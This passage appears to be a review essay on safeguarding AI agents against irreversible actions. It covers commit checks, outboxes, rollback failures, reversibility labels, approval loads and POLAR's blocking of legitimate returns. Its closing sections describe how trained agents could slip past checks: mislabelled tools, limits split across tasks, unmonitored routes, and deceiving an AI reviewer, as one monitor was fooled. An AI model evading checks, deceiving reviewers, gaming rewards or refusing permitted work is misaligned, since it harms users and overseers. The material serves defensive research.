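Chen and colleagues allow a transaction T to commit only under three conditions:

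commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) and staged(E) and recoverable(W, D).

Cₜ stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. E is the set of outside actions, which must all still be in the outbox. W and D are the agent's local writes and deletions, which the software must still be able to reverse.

The main test has 45 workflows, each with one of five risky actions: writing to a sensitive file, writing to one through a command, sending out a secret, uploading data derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once. Chen and colleagues paired each risk with nine kinds of existing defence, including prompt filters, sandbox rules and output scanners. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 workflows. The existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

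In one workflow, an agent investigating a checkout problem runs a helper command that looks routine but adds data to a configuration file for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. A defence that reads only the tool request would miss this, but Cordon runs the command in the shadow copy, where the check can detect which file changed. In another workflow, a clean-up command stays inside its permitted folder but tries to delete more files than the policy allows. A similar limit would probably miss the deletions in the orders database, because each agent removed only a few rows.

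The perfect score is less general than it looks, because Chen and colleagues built both Cordon and the workflows, and adapted the rival defences themselves. Even if the 45 workflows were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for Cordon's miss rate would extend to about 8%.

A system that blocked everything would also stop all 45, so it is also necessary to measure how well the agent does ordinary tasks with Cordon. Cordon evidently does not stop the agent from doing routine work. On part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it completed 100% either way.

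The delay Cordon adds depends on whether risky actions are approved or rejected. The 45 workflows averaged 25.55 seconds without Cordon, 31.35 seconds when a person approved every risky action, and 23.64 seconds when the system rejected them. Rejection was faster because it ended some tasks early. Excluding the wait for approval, Cordon's processing took 22% to 23% of the running time. The prototype copies the workspace for each command, which would be slow for large projects, but a training system could use copy-on-write sandboxes instead.

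Chen and colleagues also tested recovery by scripting five failures and running each three times. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no differences, and let the work continue in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with the version-control program Git left a median of 73 differences, and the work could not continue in any trial. Git restores only the files it tracks, and these agents had created others. Deleting the untracked files as well let the work continue in 12 trials, and changed file permissions caused the other three failures.

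### Holding back an email

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of handling an action that nobody can undo. In each trial, a task that includes sending an email has to be abandoned, for example because a tool fails, time runs out or another attempt at the task wins, so the email should never go out. The experiment used a real mail service and ran 500 trials for each method.

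| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensation after the failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix, which holds the email until commit | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

In a matching set of trials where the email should go out, every method delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix did not prevent unwanted emails by blocking all mail. Two older transaction methods also sent no unwanted emails once the researchers had set them up for the email tool, so the benefit comes from holding the email back, whichever system does it. Atomix's advantage is that it needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 and 50 for the older methods.

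Somebody has to label each tool in such a system as reversible or irreversible, and in the last row, one wrong label removed most of the protection.

Atomix can run several attempts at a task in parallel, commit one and abort the rest. Group-based training also runs several attempts at each task, but the designer can abort all of them. However, Mohammadi and colleagues let reversible actions, such as hotel reservations, take effect immediately and cancel them on abort. With 16 attempts per task, a hotel could receive 16 bookings and 16 cancellations. That may be acceptable for one customer planning a trip, but a training system should hold back or simulate the bookings too.

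### Restored agents that pay twice

Restoring a checkpoint does not undo a payment, and it can cause another one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and tries again. The bank checks for duplicates by comparing reference numbers, but the restored agent generates a new number, so Bob receives $1,000 in total.

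In the experiment, this happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The standard protection assumes that a program will repeat exactly the same request after a crash. Language models often don't, because tiny rounding differences can change their output even with randomness turned off.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let it reuse an approval. In another test, a manager approved the deletion of one customer's data and the agent carried it out. An employee then rewound the agent to just after the approval and directed it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected them.

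These are small tests with a single model and simulated services. But Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems, including emails sent twice and repeated charges, in 12 widely used agent frameworks.

Training software like *Belayer* also restores interrupted episodes, recovering their logs, files and running programs. But if the agent made an outside payment after the last saved point, the restored agent could pay again. Rolling back to an earlier model checkpoint could cause the same problem on a larger scale. If a designer returns to last month's weights and repeats the training since then with live tools, agents may repeat that month's purchases.

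Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call meant the same thing as a logged one, the software would return the recorded reply without acting again. Otherwise, it would block the call until somebody explicitly started a new branch. They have not built this, and they warn that the second model could make mistakes or be deceived. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends this work by measuring how five frameworks behave when they resume, and it provides a fix.

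### Which tools have an undo

A designer needs to know which actions are reversible before choosing which to hold back. Waghmare and Sufi classify 536 tools that 20 software servers offer to agents.

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can be restored exactly | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | 18 |
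| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | 115 |

Exact restoration has three conditions:

- Somebody has a complete record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

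An audit log may satisfy only the first condition. A private backup of a file satisfies the first two, but it doesn't help if the agent has already emailed the file to someone.

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) are in R4. This percentage is a share of the available tools, not of how often agents use them. It also partly reflects cautious labeling, because each tool's basic label covers its broadest effect. For example, a tool that can run any database command gets the label for its worst command, although separate rules can lower the class for a harmless query.

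The labels are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi, the only reviewer, rated 148 tools and agreed exactly with the registry on 75 (50.7%). Sufi made 139 of the ratings by approving AI suggestions in batches, so the review was not an independent check. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, Sufi put the tool in a less reversible class than the registry did. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools that the registry lists in R1, but put only two tools in that class. If Sufi's ratings are right, the registry overstates how many tools allow exact restoration.

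### Undoing the agent's work and someone else's

The recovery experiments in the same study are stronger evidence than its labels, because they ran real commands and compared the results. In one set, an agent edits a file, a person later edits a different paragraph, and somebody then undoes the agent's edit. Restoring the saved file erased the person's edit in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the latest version removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, restoring the saved file still erased the later edit, while the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

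The same problem occurred with databases. An agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also erased that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the initial and final states would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

The Git result was worse, because the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, but it was no longer committed.

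Waghmare and Sufi also tested safer methods. One reversed a database update only if the value was still the one the agent had written, so it preserved any later change by somebody else. The researchers chose the cases deliberately and made the edits one at a time, so the experiments show that recovery can destroy later work but don't measure how often this would happen.

Some conflicts are harder to detect. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command-line system that keeps the old version of every changed file and compares version numbers before undoing anything. In one of the paper's examples, an operation installs a software package and a later one installs another package that depends on it. Undoing only the first operation breaks the second package, even if no file has two competing edits. The paper presents a design without measurements, but the example applies to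 any shared server on which agents install software.

Private copies for each training episode avoid these conflicts, because nobody else edits them.

### Looking for a way back

POLAR blocks a tool call unless it finds a good enough way to reverse it. It improved task reward in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business. In an additional experiment on airline tasks with one small model, the full system raised the average reward by 0.080, while a version without any usable reversal rules, which blocked almost every change, raised it by 0.087. Searching for ways to reverse calls may therefore have added nothing beyond the effect of blocking them.

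POLAR's refusals may have hurt performance in the retail tests. Kang and colleagues treat returns and exchanges as outside effects, so POLAR blocked them even though customers can have good reasons to request them. POLAR blocked 150 returns attempted by one of the larger models, whose average retail reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Nobody labelled which of the study's 1,745 blocked decisions were harmful, so the experiment can't show how often POLAR blocked legitimate work or whether the lower reward came with any gain in safety.

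*SagaLLM* (2025) uses compensation instead. It records how a plan's steps depend on each other and, when one fails, runs compensating actions for the affected steps. Its tests used models from early 2025 on four planning problems. In one problem, a traffic accident during wedding preparations triples driving times to and from an airport. Claude 3.7 acknowledged the accident but didn't update the driving times. DeepSeek R1 told a driver who had already reached the airport to set out for it. SagaLLM handled the change correctly.

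SagaLLM's experiments are case studies about revising timetables. They report no success rates and involve no real bookings to cancel. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM because it relies on a language model to find each compensating action and its inputs, so the repair can contain the same kinds of error as the original work.

Recovery is rare in research on agents that keep information between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works and found that only 27, or 6%, offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey is not exhaustive, but it included specific searches for work on rollback and related subjects, which makes the low number more convincing. Because evidence on recovery is so scarce, even Cordon's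 15 recovery trials are useful.

### Approvals for 100,000 episodes

Many deployed systems request a person's approval before doing anything hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often their rules would trigger such requests by applying them to recorded agent runs. In 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.57 times per run. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

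That may be tolerable for someone supervising one agent. For 100,000 training episodes, it comes to

100,000 × 1,904 / 1,209 ≈ 157,000 requests.

At 30 seconds per request, a person would need about 1,300 hours to answer the requests from 100,000 episodes, and training can use that many episodes quickly. Xiaomi reports about 25,000 episodes per update, which would produce nearly 40,000 requests. An agent that is still exploring might produce more, because the recorded runs came from a finished model.

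Requesting approval less often helps only a little. A simpler policy that required approval only for the most severe actions would still have produced 1,087 requests, or about 90,000 per 100,000 episodes. It would also have caught only nine of the 29 actions that the study could link to successful attacks, compared with all 29 under the full policy. Gyawali and colleagues suggest grouping requests, and in their example four outside calls need a single approval. A fourfold reduction in the full policy's requests would leave about 39,000 per 100,000 episodes.

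An AI model can review some actions in place of a person. In *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), agents take reversible actions without asking. Other actions go to a second model, which discusses them with the agent and looks for a safer way to do the same work. If they don't find one, the software asks a person. A training run would need to automate that last decision too.

Refusal is the easiest default to enforce. It works when the agent can finish the task another way, but it can leave a task with no honest solution, and training on that task rewards only cheating. Refusing legitimate requests may also explain POLAR's lower retail rewards.

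A simulated reply avoids that problem. Atomix and Cordon acknowledge that an email is in a queue, which need not deceive the agent, especially if the deployed system will use a queue too. For actions that need a fuller answer, training software already has some of the features needed to reuse results. *TVCACHE* (2026), for example, stores the results of agents' tool calls during training. A sensible arrangement would queue actions that need no answer, simulate those that do where possible, and refuse the rest.

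The outbox is useful even if the designer aborts every episode after scoring it, because it lists every external action the agent attempted. When regrading, the designer could search that list and penalise unwanted messages or purchases that did not affect the original score.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026) shows that automatic controls are practical in a real training run. Its developers restrict network access, intercept some tool calls before they run and exclude confirmed reward hacks from training. Excluding hacks could create the same incentive as Cursor's early rule of discarding invalid tool calls. Giving hacks a negative reward would avoid this.

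### Learning to get past the check

Small error rates are more serious in training, because a model can make thousands of attempts against the same check and receive a reward when one gets through. The email test had zero releases in 500 trials, but the 95% confidence interval for the release rate extends to 0.74%. At that rate, an update with 25,000 episodes, each attempting one forbidden outside action, would release about 185 of those actions. If those episodes scored well, the next version of the model would be more likely to repeat what had worked.

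These systems are vulnerable to wrong labels. In a separate test by Mohammadi and colleagues, mislabeling actions led to the release of 17 of 200 irreversible ones. An agent could exploit such a mistake without understanding the labels, by trying different tools until one worked.

Limits can fail in a similar way. Suppose the policy blocks any transaction that deletes more than 20 files. If the system commits after each episode, 100 agents working on the same storage could delete 19 files each, or 1,900 in total, without breaking the rule. Cordon checks all the actions in one task together, but a new task starts a new transaction.

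An agent might also find a route around the check. Cordon's guarantees cover only operations that pass through it, and Chen and colleagues warn about unsupported plugins and tools with hidden effects. OpenAI's package server was such a route, because its designers had approved the connection for another purpose.

Using an AI reviewer adds the risk that an agent will persuade it to approve an action it should reject. L3M prevents an agent from approving its own actions and gives the reviewer no tools. These are good precautions, but the reviewer may still accept a false explanation, as Anthropic's monitor did when it read Claude Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that rewinding an agent does not recall anything that has already left the machine, so the effects of a mistaken approval can be permanent.

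*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) provides the closest evidence on training against a check, and its results are encouraging. It trains agents on the verdicts of software that blocks tool calls forbidden by a written policy. The software had to intervene in 39.2% of episodes before training and 8.8% afterwards. With the software switched off, the trained agent broke the policy in 9.2% of episodes, so it had largely learned to follow the policy without relying on the block.

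Training also reduced the loss of task success from refusals. Adding the check to the untrained agent lowered its task success from 35.5% to 32.2%. In a related comparison, training on the verdicts raised success from 34.8% to 46.0% and reduced policy violations from 34.8% to 14.1%. An agent trained on only two of the three groups of tasks still improved, with violations in 16.7% of episodes. The improvement also extended to a kind of attack absent from training.

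These results suggest that agents can learn to comply with a check instead of evading it, at least when they can succeed within the rules. They are weaker evidence about evasion, because the written policy defines what counts as a violation. If an agent finds a harmful action that the policy doesn't cover, the reward may not penalize it and the test may not count it as a violation.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Mohammadi and colleagues trained agents against their checks, so their perfect scores apply only to agents that had no chance to learn from failed attempts. A stronger test would train agents against a commit check and count the changes that got past it, using a separate monitor that had no influence on the reward.
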